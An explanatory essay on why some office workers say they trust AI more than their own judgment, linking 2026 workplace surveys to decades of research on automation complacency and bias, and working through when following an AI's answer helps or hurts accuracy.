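# Workers' trust in AI over their own judgment, and what research on automation complacency explains

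## Trust, reliance and complacency: the terms and their origin in aviation

Office workers now use AI for part of their writing, research and analysis. In the survey for *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), a report from the communications software company GoTo, 28% of employees said they trust AI more than their own judgment.

The worry behind that figure is older than language models. Since the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have studied pilots and plant operators who stopped checking a machine that was nearly always right. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of that research, Lee and See (2004) cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. They also cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Office workers who use AI, like pilots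 and ships' officers, answer for the result while a machine does much of the work, and the machine is right often enough that checking it feels like wasted effort. Researchers needed a fairly strict vocabulary to distinguish attitudes, such as the one reported in the survey, from behavior, such as what the crews did in these accidents.

### The terms, in one example

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system to summarise a market for a client. Every figure in the two-page summary is correct except annual growth, which is given as 14% instead of 4%.

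*Trust* is the worker's attitude before she does anything with the AI's summary. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as pasting the growth figure into the client's presentation. She can rely on the AI without trusting it because her deadline is in ten minutes, or trust it without relying on it because her employer bans it. *Self-confidence* is her estimate of how well she would write the summary without the AI. A worker who claims to trust AI more than their own judgment is comparing trust with self-confidence, and may hold that view because they have a high opinion of the AI or a low opinion of themselves.

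*Calibration* is the match between a user's trust and how often the system is right. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Above the line is *overtrust*, which is more trust than the system's ability warrants, and below it is distrust. If the AI gets 95 of every 100 figures right and the analyst expects that rate, her trust is well calibrated. She will still meet a false figure now and then, so one error doesn't prove overtrust. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. An analyst who trusts the AI's prose but not its numbers trusts one function of the system, which a survey question about "AI" in general cannot detect.

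Whether a choice counts as *over-reliance* or *under-reliance* depends on its result. She over-relies if she uses the 14% when her own judgment, or a minute spent checking the original source, would have given her a better number. She under-relies if she spots the false figure, throws away the whole summary and writes a worse one by hand. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues note in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research has often found operators doing both.

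*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for, so that failures go unnoticed. Suppose an analyst used to check three figures in every AI summary. After some months without an error she checks none, and an incorrect figure of 14% goes to the client. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions include three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and a performance failure follows. The last condition is contentious because it makes the argument circular: researchers infer complacency from the missed failure and then use complacency to explain it. Some researchers would instead compare a person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. On that view the analyst was already complacent in the months when nothing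 went wrong, but showing this would require estimating how often the AI errs and how much harm an error does.

Complacency is also distinct from trust. Merritt and colleagues point out that other tasks can pull a person's attention away from monitoring even when trust is low.

*Automation bias* means using a system's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the analyst's software marks doubtful figures but not the 14%, so she assumes the 14% is correct. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice, often despite evidence within reach. The analyst makes this error if she uses the 14% even though an industry report open on her desk gives 4%.

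Some of the literature uses "reliance" more narrowly. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use it only for accepting the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and use "compliance" for acting on an alarm or a recommendation. The two terms correspond roughly to the two kinds of error. The broader sense of "reliance" covers both and suits office work better, because a written summary usually arrives without an alarm.

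### From incident reports to a theory of trust

"Complacency" entered this research as a word in accident and incident reports. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) summarised the first three months of a NASA programme that gathers reports of aviation incidents and hazards, in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) repeats that programme's definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that can lead to non-vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The word was soon in general use among investigators, and the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* lists a contribution called "Complacency - It Kills".

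The crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 shows the kind of event they had in mind. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) recount in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that the aircraft went down in clear weather. The crew was absorbed by a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Gouraud and colleagues also cite a later analysis of the NASA database by Mosier and colleagues, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of incidents where over-reliance on automation was a suspected factor. Flights on which the crew relied on the automation and landed safely generate no incident report, so the 77% does not measure how often reliance ends badly.

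The term "complacency" had doubters early on. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the word's use in safety investigations, includes an early definition in which experience, training and knowledge contribute to complacency, even though they should prevent accidents. It also cites a 1981 paper by E. L. Wiener, who asked in the title whether the term is useful for air safety. The dispute continues, according to SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry on an aviation safety reference site. Critics cited there object that such words replace one big term with another, whereas an explanation would break the big term into smaller ones. For example, writing that a crew missed the descent because it was complacent adds little to writing that it missed the descent. This is a good objection, and it explains the appeal of definitions based on how often people check or where they look.

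*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) shifted attention from the operator's state of mind to the operator's job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are essentially monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

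Taking over manual control requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like the novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. And a takeover usually comes after something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

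Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor for more than about half an hour a source on which very little happens. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to confirm that the machine is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because an operator who cannot reproduce the machine's decisions can only judge whether they look acceptable.

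Her short paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new experiment, but its argument applies to the analyst. If the analyst no longer builds market estimates herself, she may lose the sense of proportion that would have made 14% look odd. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The office equivalent of those later generations is a junior analyst who has only edited AI summaries. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* also applies Bainbridge's argument to white-collar work, where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) work under a human monitor.

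In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the classification the field still uses. *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could help, and its common cause is false alarms, which are hard to avoid. Suppose, for example, that 10 figures in 1,000 are wrong, and a checking tool catches 9 of them but also marks 5% of the correct ones. The analyst sees about 59 marks, of which only 9 are justified, and will probably switch the tool off.

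Parasuraman and Riley used *abuse* to describe what designers and managers, rather than operators, do when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the person's role becomes a by-product of the machine's. An example would be a department head who replaces two analysts with an AI system and asks the remaining one to approve thirty summaries a day. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an unchecked figure is not necessarily the fault of the person who let it through.

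Lee and See then borrow a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, and treat trust as an attitude. The analyst believes that past summaries were accurate, so she trusts the system, intends to use this summary, and does so unless something intervenes. Trust therefore "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". It matters most when the system is too complex to understand fully and too fast or too large to supervise directly.

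Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust: what the system has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). The analyst has plenty of information about performance but very little about process, and Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these kinds tends to be fragile.

### What a worker says, what a worker does, and what comes of it

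Discussions of the 28% tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that workers say they trust AI more, that they follow it more, and that they do worse as a result.

Stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. Drnec and colleagues reviewed studies in which people reported high trust in an automated system but chose to work manually. In other studies they reviewed, people reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. Something like this second pattern, reliance despite low trust, also occurs in offices. In GoTo's survey, 43% of employees said they had used AI output that they suspected was low in quality or might contain errors or fabrications, such as made-up numbers.

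Following the AI more doesn't necessarily make anyone's work worse. If the system gets growth figures right more often than the analyst does, she will do better on average by following it, even counting the week when it gives her the 14%. To show harm, a researcher has to compare the analyst's results with what she would have achieved alone or with a reasonable amount of checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. These cases show that the harm is real, but not how common it is among people who say they trust AI.

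People whose survey answers suggest complacency can be better at catching automation failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This is one result under one condition, but it is a reason to be careful about treating survey answers as a measure of error.

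### How a language model differs from an autopilot

Bainbridge observed that a sudden, complete breakdown is fairly easy to spot. Automatic control is more dangerous when it compensates for a growing fault, because it "camouflages" the fault until it is out of hand. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A language model generally does not. It writes the false 14% in the same fluent sentences as the correct figures around it, without warning. A human colleague's careless numbers often come with careless prose, which gives the reader a cue that the model's text lacks.

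A pilot also has instruments that do not depend on the autopilot, such as the altimeter, which shows any loss of height. The L-1011 crew missed theirs because they weren't looking at it. The analyst's equivalent is the original source, which she has to go and find. Some AI products link to sources, which shortens the search, but the links don't alert her when the AI has made an error.

Gouraud and colleagues describe operators who overtrust systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. A language model has no single failure rate, because how often it errs depends on the subject, the wording of the request and the version of the model. The analyst can therefore infer rather little from fifty accurate summaries of large listed companies about the fifty-first, on a small private one. Errors are also far more familiar to users of language models. In a GoTo survey, 45% of employees said that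 AI tools often give low-quality output with errors. This counts against simply applying findings from aviation, where the classic worry is a machine that almost never fails.

The work is different too. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies to someone watching a display on which little happens, whereas the analyst reads a finished document and can usually put it aside and come back to it. Bainbridge's points about lost practice, and about judging answers one could not have produced, apply more directly. The analyst may also learn of her mistake much later than a crew that fails to notice a descent, which finds out within minutes. A false growth rate can stay in a client's plan for a year, and until someone catches it, she counts the summary as one more that was right.

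## What workers say about trusting AI over themselves

Two surveys published in 2026 asked office workers whether they trust AI more than their own judgment. Between November 2025 and January 2026, GoTo and the research firm Workplace Intelligence conducted one of them with 1,250 full-time knowledge workers in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, India and Brazil. Of these workers, 28% said yes.

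A similar share, 29%, think AI does their job better than they can, and 30% feel they can't function without it. All three figures are higher for Gen Z (people born from about 1997 on), at 38%, 35% and 40%.

The three statements measure different things, though they sound alike. An analyst whose employer has doubled her weekly quota of summaries may be unable to cope without AI and still think her own summaries are better. GoTo doesn't report how much the answers overlap, so the same people may have given all three, or as much as 87% of the sample may have given exactly one.

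The gap between 38% and 28% also understates the difference between younger and older workers, because the 28% includes Gen Z. GoTo doesn't report what share of the sample was Gen Z, but if it was a quarter, the rate among everyone else would be about 25%.

Charter, a workplace research and media company, ran the other survey in August 2026. It questioned 5,002 US office workers, all of whom use AI at work and have an employer with at least 100 staff. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports the results by rank:

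| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributors (no one reports to them) | 2,952 | 16.3% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |

These percentages correspond to about 481 individual contributors, 538 managers and 165 executives, a total of 1,184 people, or 24% of the sample. That overall figure depends on whom Charter recruited, since managers and executives make up 41% of its respondents. In a company where one AI user in five is a manager or executive, the same rates would give about 20%.

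Charter's 24% and GoTo's 28% aren't directly comparable, because everyone in Charter's sample uses AI at work, while only 82% of the employees GoTo surveyed do. If none of GoTo's non-users said they trust AI more than themselves, the rate among its users was about 34%, ten points above Charter's. The mix of countries or the wording of the question might explain that gap, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

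Most of the attention went to executives, who were about twice as likely as individual contributors to say yes. If the respondents are treated as a random sample, this 16.5-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it is far too large to be sampling error. Executives and managers differ by only 2 points, with a margin of nearly 5, so the data give no reason to think that executives trust AI more or less than managers do.

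Charter's co-authors wrote that executives are "doing it more than anyone", referring to cognitive offloading, the use of tools such as AI to reduce mental effort. On the trust question, at least, managers scored as high as executives. Offloading, like reliance, is also a behaviour, so it can occur without trust.

### Surveys that seem to disagree

Other surveys from the same year give the impression that hardly anyone trusts AI over a person. SurveyMonkey (2026), which surveys workers quarterly with the broadcaster CNBC, concluded that workers "show no signs of overreliance". O'Bannon's *Workplace Trust in AI* (2026) reported that 97% of workers in a survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, put human judgment first. SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* (2026) covered a survey by the company Connext Global. Dallas Express' *Executives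 Love AI, Workers Don't* (2026) said that a study of 3,750 people by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, exposed a "massive trust gap".

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Now | Over 1,000 employed people in the US | Where they turn first | 97% turn to their own judgment, coworkers or managers before AI |
| SurveyMonkey and CNBC | Workers who use AI | What they do first when they meet a task | 6% go to AI; 58% try to work it out themselves; 30% do not use AI for problem-solving |
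| Connext | 1,000 US adults who use AI at work | How much supervision AI needs | 17% say minimal; 35% say light review; 35% say dedicated human oversight |
| WalkMe | Executives and employees | Whether they trust AI with important decisions | 61% of executives and 9% of employees do |

Resume Now and SurveyMonkey both asked about the order in which people consult sources, and got similar answers. About 3% of the workers Resume Now surveyed turn to AI first, compared with 6% of the AI users SurveyMonkey surveyed. Excluding people who never use AI for problem-solving raises SurveyMonkey's figure only to about 9%.

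Whether people think before or after consulting AI is weak evidence of whose answer they accept. Suppose the analyst with the false growth figure first estimates growth from memory at about 4%, then asks the AI, sees 14% and decides that the AI must be right. Resume Now would count her among the 97% and SurveyMonkey among the 58%, and she could truthfully tell GoTo that she trusts AI more than her own judgment. She has also over-relied on the AI, since her own figure was right. SurveyMonkey's conclusion about overreliance therefore doesn't follow from its question.

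Another problem with the 97% figure is that it combines a worker's own judgment with that of coworkers and managers. A new employee who doubts his own judgment and always asks his manager counts as putting human judgment first.

Connext and WalkMe asked questions closer to what people would delegate. Here too, a worker could consistently answer yes to GoTo's question and no to theirs. If the analyst thinks the AI gets 90 market figures in 100 right and that she would get 80, she has good reason to trust the AI more than herself and to want someone to look for the 10 it gets wrong. Whether she has estimated the two rates correctly is a separate question.

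GoTo's own data also suggest that trusting AI more than oneself need not mean trusting it fully, since 76% of its employees said AI tools often produce output that requires revision. That figure and the 28% who trust AI more than themselves add up to 104%, so if the same employees answered both questions, at least 4% of them must have given both answers. Anywhere from a seventh to all of those who trust AI more than themselves could therefore also think its output often requires revision.

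"Requires revision" is also a vague phrase. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by the research institute Epoch AI, workers reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and substantially reworking or redoing only 5%. This doesn't contradict GoTo's finding, since someone who fixes the tone of every AI email would report both that output often needs revision and that the edits are minor. But the 76% doesn't show that three-quarters of employees regularly find serious mistakes.

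Much of the disagreement disappears if we look only at non-executive employees and group the results by question. Between 3% and 6% turn to AI first. The share who would trust it with important decisions, or let it run with little supervision, is 9% in WalkMe's survey and 17% in Connext's, although Connext's sample may include some executives. Between 16% and 28% say they trust AI more than their own judgment. All of these figures could be true of the same workforce.

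Executives fit this pattern less well. In WalkMe's survey, 61% trust AI with important decisions, nearly twice the 32.8% in Charter's survey who trust it over their own judgment. If handing over an important decision were the bigger step, WalkMe's figure should be lower than Charter's. Executives may have taken "trust with" to mean that AI can contribute to a decision they still make themselves, or the two companies may have recruited different kinds of executives.

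### When the comparison is with a colleague

Several surveys of business leaders are easy to confuse with Charter's because they compare AI with other people. *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice?* (Shein, 2025) describes a survey by the software company SAP in which 74% of executives placed more confidence in AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. Futurism reports on a survey of 200 British business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, in which 46% said they now rely on AI's advice more than on their colleagues'.

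Both figures are higher than Charter's 32.8%, possibly because an executive can trust AI less than her own judgment but more than her colleagues'. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) quotes Brian Elliott, a former Slack executive who co-wrote Charter's report, on a case that may fit. A finance chief puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on the result. He is trusting the tool over a colleague who spent weeks on the work, but we don't know whether he would trust it over himself on a question of finance. Charter asked about colleagues separately and found that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague.

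In SurveyMonkey's survey, 23% of AI users had redirected a colleague to AI before offering their own help. Half of them said they wanted coworkers to be more self-sufficient, and 34% said AI gives a good enough answer. So workers who do this may be protecting their own time rather than judging whose answer is better.

3Gem came closer than most to asking what happens when a person and an AI disagree. Of its 200 leaders, 140 said they had second-guessed their own ideas when these conflicted with AI's recommendations. But a sensible person second-guesses an idea on hearing any competent objection, and may still keep it. SAP's survey went further, with 44% of executives saying they would let AI override a decision they had already planned. They were predicting their own behavior, though, and nobody checked what they later did.

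### How much weight the answers can bear

Companies with a commercial interest in the findings paid for much of this evidence. GoTo sells AI-enabled communications and IT support tools, and its report recommends clearer policies, more training and "practical AI tools". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, points out that WalkMe sells the fix for the gap its own data describe. A commercial interest influences which questions a company asks and which results it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the percentages false. GoTo printed its 28% in a chapter called "Irresponsible AI Use", although the figure doesn't show that those workers used AI irresponsibly.

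A more serious weakness is that GoTo doesn't publish its survey questions. Its method note gives the dates, the countries and the number of respondents, but not the margin of error or how it found respondents. By contrast, Pew Research Center (2025) published the questions from its survey on AI and work as respondents saw them, along with the sample size of 8,750 and the margin of error of 1.4 percentage points.

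The textbook formula gives a margin of error of about 1 point for a random sample of 8,750. Pew's is a third wider because surveys have to weight their respondents to resemble the population, which adds uncertainty. If Charter's margins need a similar correction, the one on the gap between executives and individual contributors grows from about 4 points to 6, still well below the 16.5-point gap itself. But margins of error don't account for the possibility that people who join survey panels feel differently about AI from people who don't.

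The wording matters because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. GoTo's results read as though employees had agreed or disagreed with a list of statements ("Trust AI more than their own judgment", "Think AI is doing their job better than they can"). Even a little acquiescence can change such results a lot. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of workers really trusted AI more than themselves and one in ten of the others agreed out of habit, the survey result would be 28%.

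To test whether some workers agree with whatever statement they are given, a survey could give half the sample the opposite statement, "I trust my own judgment more than AI". If 28% agree with the first version and 90% with the second, some of them would probably have agreed with either. A better question would replace the agree/disagree format with a choice between "AI", "myself", "about the same" and "it depends on the task". Many workers would probably choose the last option, since a worker may trust AI over herself for a spreadsheet formula but not for deciding whom to promote. Batchelder's account of Charter's survey narrows the subject to "work decisions", which helps a little, but work decisions include both the formula and the promotion.

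People's accounts of their own abilities don't always fit together, either. Digi24's Romanian-language article *Utilizatorii serviciilor de inteligență artificială consideră că pe ei îi face mai deștepți, iar pe ceilalți mai proști* reports on a poll of 2,000 adults by the research company Public First. Nearly four in five thought they could keep up their performance at work or university if AI disappeared tomorrow, yet 86% said AI regularly lets them complete tasks they otherwise couldn't. If the same people answered both questions, at least roughly two-thirds must have said both. Those answers are hard to reconcile unless the tasks don't count towards their performance.

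Taken at face value, the Public First poll shows that only about one person in five doubted they could manage without AI, compared with GoTo's 30% who feel they can't function without it. The samples differ, and so does the tone of the questions. The phrase "can't function" encourages people to complain about modern work, while a question about keeping up their performance encourages them to defend their competence. That difference in tone alone may explain the ten-point gap.

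WalkMe published a separate poll of 2,037 working US adults in August 2026. Lichtenberg reports that 90% feel confident using AI, while only 24.6% say it works on the first try. These answers can be consistent, because a worker who expects to need three attempts and knows how to make the second and third can reasonably feel confident. Confidence in using AI also differs from both trust in the AI and self-confidence, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether a worker would believe the AI or their own judgment.

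Peck notes that Charter recorded what executives say about their trust in AI, not whether they follow its advice when making consequential decisions. Charter's figures on fact-checking are also self-reported. According to Batchelder, 81% of executives say they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Both figures may be too high because conscientious people are expected to fact-check, and a questionnaire can't show whether executives exaggerate more than workers.

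### Why executives say yes more often

Charter and WalkMe both found that executives were more likely than ordinary employees to express trust in AI. The surveys used different questions and different samples, so the direction of the difference is fairly well supported. Its size is less certain, because executives were twice as likely to express trust in one survey and almost seven times as likely in the other. The explanations offered for the difference are conjecture, because no survey described here tested them.

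Elliott's first explanation, he told Batchelder, is that AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are much of what a leader needs, while workers deal with specifics "where AI's gaps show". This is plausible. AI may make fewer mistakes on executives' questions, which would give them good reason to trust it more. But it may make just as many, and executives may trust it more only because they have had less chance to notice them. The analyst with an industry report open can see that 14% is wrong, while the executive who reads one line saying that the market is "growing strongly" has nothing to check it against.

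Elliott also points to pressure. He says executives have to produce answers quickly, and AI suits a habit many of them already have of being "seldom wrong, never in doubt". This makes sense as a reason for using AI, but it explains less convincingly why they trust AI over themselves, since people who are never in doubt should rate their own judgment highly and answer no. Elliott's other remark to Peck, about executives who feel they have to "fake it until you make it", fits the survey answer better because it describes people who look confident but privately aren't.

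*C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (KUNGFU.AI and Wakefield Research, 2026) reports that 74% of 300 top executives at large US companies said they had projected more confidence in their company's AI strategy than they felt. Their willingness to admit this in a survey suggests that they are franker in surveys than with their boards, so the finding doesn't show that executives' survey answers about AI are equally inflated. KUNGFU.AI sells consulting on AI strategy, so doubt among executives is good for its business.

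Charter found executives 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI output that they doubt. Elliott also thinks this is "almost certainly" because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. That may be right, but "almost certainly" is strong, since the published figures don't establish a motive. Using output despite doubting it is reliance without trust, so it can't explain why executives say they trust AI more. It suggests that executives would rely on AI more than workers do even if they trusted it no more.

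Two more ordinary explanations deserve at least as much attention. One is general enthusiasm. In Charter's survey, 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's impact on their organisation, compared with 56% of employees. People who are pleased with AI overall may answer any question about it favourably, including one about judgment. The other is frequency of use. SurveyMonkey found that 60% of daily users say AI has improved their critical thinking, compared with 45% of all AI users. If executives use AI more often than their staff do, that may explain part of the gap between them. It's unclear whether frequent use leads to favourable views, since people who like a tool also use it more. Comparing executives and workers who use AI equally often and are equally optimistic about it would show how much of the difference is left for rank to explain.

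### Why the youngest workers are harder to place

In GoTo's figures, the youngest employees appear to trust AI over themselves the most. This is surprising given Charter's result, because executives tend to be older. Elliott says that Charter found sharper divides by career stage than by age. Batchelder contrasts the executives with a sceptical Gen Z, citing a study by Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures that surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29. Among those with jobs, 69% said they trust work done without AI more than AI-assisted work, and only 3% said they most trust work done entirely by AI.

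Gallup, though, asked whether AI makes work more trustworthy in general, without specifying who would do the work without AI. A 23-year-old in her first job may trust an experienced colleague's report more than anything that involves AI, and still trust AI more than herself. She would then be among both Gallup's sceptics and GoTo's 38%. The two surveys conflict only if young workers were thinking of their own unaided work when they answered Gallup.

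Inexperience could therefore explain GoTo's result, since new employees have had little time to learn how good their judgment is and may rate it low. WalkMe's August poll provides weak evidence for this. In the poll, 45% of Gen Z workers admitted to pretending to have more AI skill than they do, compared with 13% of baby boomers, and people who feel secure in their abilities have less need to pretend. But Gen Z was also the most confident group, with 94.1% saying they feel confident using AI.

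Greater use is another possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Gen Z leads the workplace in adopting AI, even though nearly a fifth of them worry about losing their jobs to it. Again, though, adoption and trust can each encourage the other.

A third possibility is that young workers are more willing to say such things. Wherever GoTo gives a separate figure for Gen Z, it is above the average for all employees. Gen Z is more likely to say that AI has worsened their social skills at work (37% against 31%), that relying on it will hurt their career prospects (50% against 41%) and that they have blamed it for their own mistakes (30% against 17%). Heavy use of AI might produce this pattern, but so would a stronger tendency to agree with statements or less embarrassment about admitting faults. The reversed version of the trust question would help identify people who agree out of habit,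 because they would agree with both versions.

It would also help to publish trust by age within each rank, so that readers could compare 28-year-old managers with 28-year-olds who manage nobody. It would be even better to ask each person to rate separately how often the AI is right about a particular kind of task and how often they would be right alone. A nervous junior employee and an enthusiastic executive may give the same answer to GoTo's question, the junior because she rates herself at 50 out of 100 and the executive because he rates the AI at 95.

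## When trusting the AI over oneself is a mistake

The nervous junior and the enthusiastic executive could both be right to trust the AI over themselves, if they have correctly estimated its accuracy and their own. Whether they are right depends on how often the AI and the person each get this particular kind of work right, which an average over all their work can hide.

### The standard for a single task

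Following the AI on a task improves a worker's chance of a correct result only if the AI is more likely than she is to be right, given what she can tell about the task beforehand. Her choice matters only when she and the AI would give different answers.

Suppose that 80% of the analyst's tasks are routine, such as a summary of a large listed company, and 20% are unusual, such as one on a small private firm that publishes little. The AI is right on 95% of the routine tasks and 45% of the unusual ones, while she is right on 70% of both. Over 1,000 tasks, she has these options:

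| Whose answer she uses | Routine tasks right (of 800) | Unusual tasks right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI's | 760 | 90 | 850 (85%) |
| Always her own | 560 | 140 | 700 (70%) |
| The AI's on routine tasks, her own on unusual ones | 760 | 140 | 900 (90%) |

The worker would be right that the AI is 15 percentage points more accurate than she is. But if she therefore follows it every time, she will get 50 fewer correct results than she could have.

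She reaches 90% only if she always recognises an unusual task. Overriding the AI raises her chance of being right by 25 percentage points on an unusual task and lowers it by 25 points on a routine one. Because routine tasks are four times as common, overriding improves her overall accuracy only if the share of unusual tasks on which she does it is more than four times the share of routine ones. If she spots 80% of the unusual tasks and mistakes 10% of the routine ones for unusual, she reaches 87%. If she spots every unusual task but also overrides the AI on a quarter of the routine ones, she is back at 85%, the same as if she had followed the AI throughout.

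An analyst who can't tell the two kinds of task apart should therefore follow the AI every time. She will over-rely on it on some tasks, but she has no better policy until she learns to recognize those tasks.

The cost of errors matters as well as their number. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which people's reliance depends on how likely they think the system and they themselves are to be right, and on what an error would cost. Suppose an error costs £100 to put right on a routine task and £500 on an unusual one. Always following the AI leads to 40 routine errors and 110 unusual ones, which cost £59,000. If the worker does everything herself, she makes 240 routine errors and 60 unusual ones, which cost £54,000. Working alone is less accurate but costs less, because most of her errors are on routine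 tasks, where they are cheaper to fix.

The standard also requires a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a summary is partly correct, the analyst can apply the standard to each claim instead of the whole document. The standard is harder to apply to a decision about whom to promote, because nobody finds out how the other candidate would have done.

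### What a human check can add

A person who checks the AI's work can improve the result only when the AI is wrong and she is right. How often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap, which can't be calculated from their success rates alone.

If the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's, both are wrong on 12 of the 800 routine tasks and 33 of the 200 unusual ones. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would then get 955 of the 1,000 tasks right. If the errors overlap as much as the two error rates allow, both are wrong on 40 routine tasks and 60 unusual ones, and the same person would get only 900 right. The analyst already gets 900 right by sorting tasks by type, so comparing the two answers one by one would add nothing in that case.

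A worker and an AI can make the same error when they draw on the same material. Suppose a trade magazine misprinted 4% growth as 14%, the AI repeats the figure, and an analyst remembers reading it. Her memory and the AI's answer agree because both come from the misprint. The same thing happens to a reviewer who learned about a market mainly from earlier AI summaries. Looking up the original accounts avoids the problem because any errors in them have a different origin, though this may not always be worth the time.

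### How AI compares with professionals

Nobody has published the analyst's two success rates for office work in general. The closest data come from two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI) that compare AI's finished work with a professional's.

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet, and takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI versions, spending more than an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the human's on 47.6% of these tasks.

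That figure is a year old, and OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). OpenAI sells both models, so it has an interest in the result. The grading also wasn't fully blind. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. When professionals judged the same pair of products, they agreed 71% of the time, so some of the wins and losses reflect taste.

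A win rate also reflects more than accuracy, because the graders took style and layout into account. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on accuracy. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated. A summary with a false 14% in it could win its comparison if the human version was dull and the grader didn't look up the number. So an 83% win rate doesn't mean that the AI is right 83% of the time, much less that the professional is right only 17% of the time.

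Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses an adapted version of GDPval to rank newer models against one another on an Elo scale, like chess players. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means it would win about 44% of their direct comparisons. The ranking doesn't measure how either model compares with professionals, but a worker who assumes that the newest version is better at her own tasks may be wrong.

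GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge of an organisation, personal data, specialised company software or talking to other people. Its prompts also supply the full context of each task, and the models did worse when given less. In an office, working out what the client wants is often a good part of the job, and an employee who has met the client has an advantage there.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, test AI on 240 whole freelance projects, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. Scale Labs, one of the organisations behind the test, reports on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*,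 that three evaluators decide by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement.

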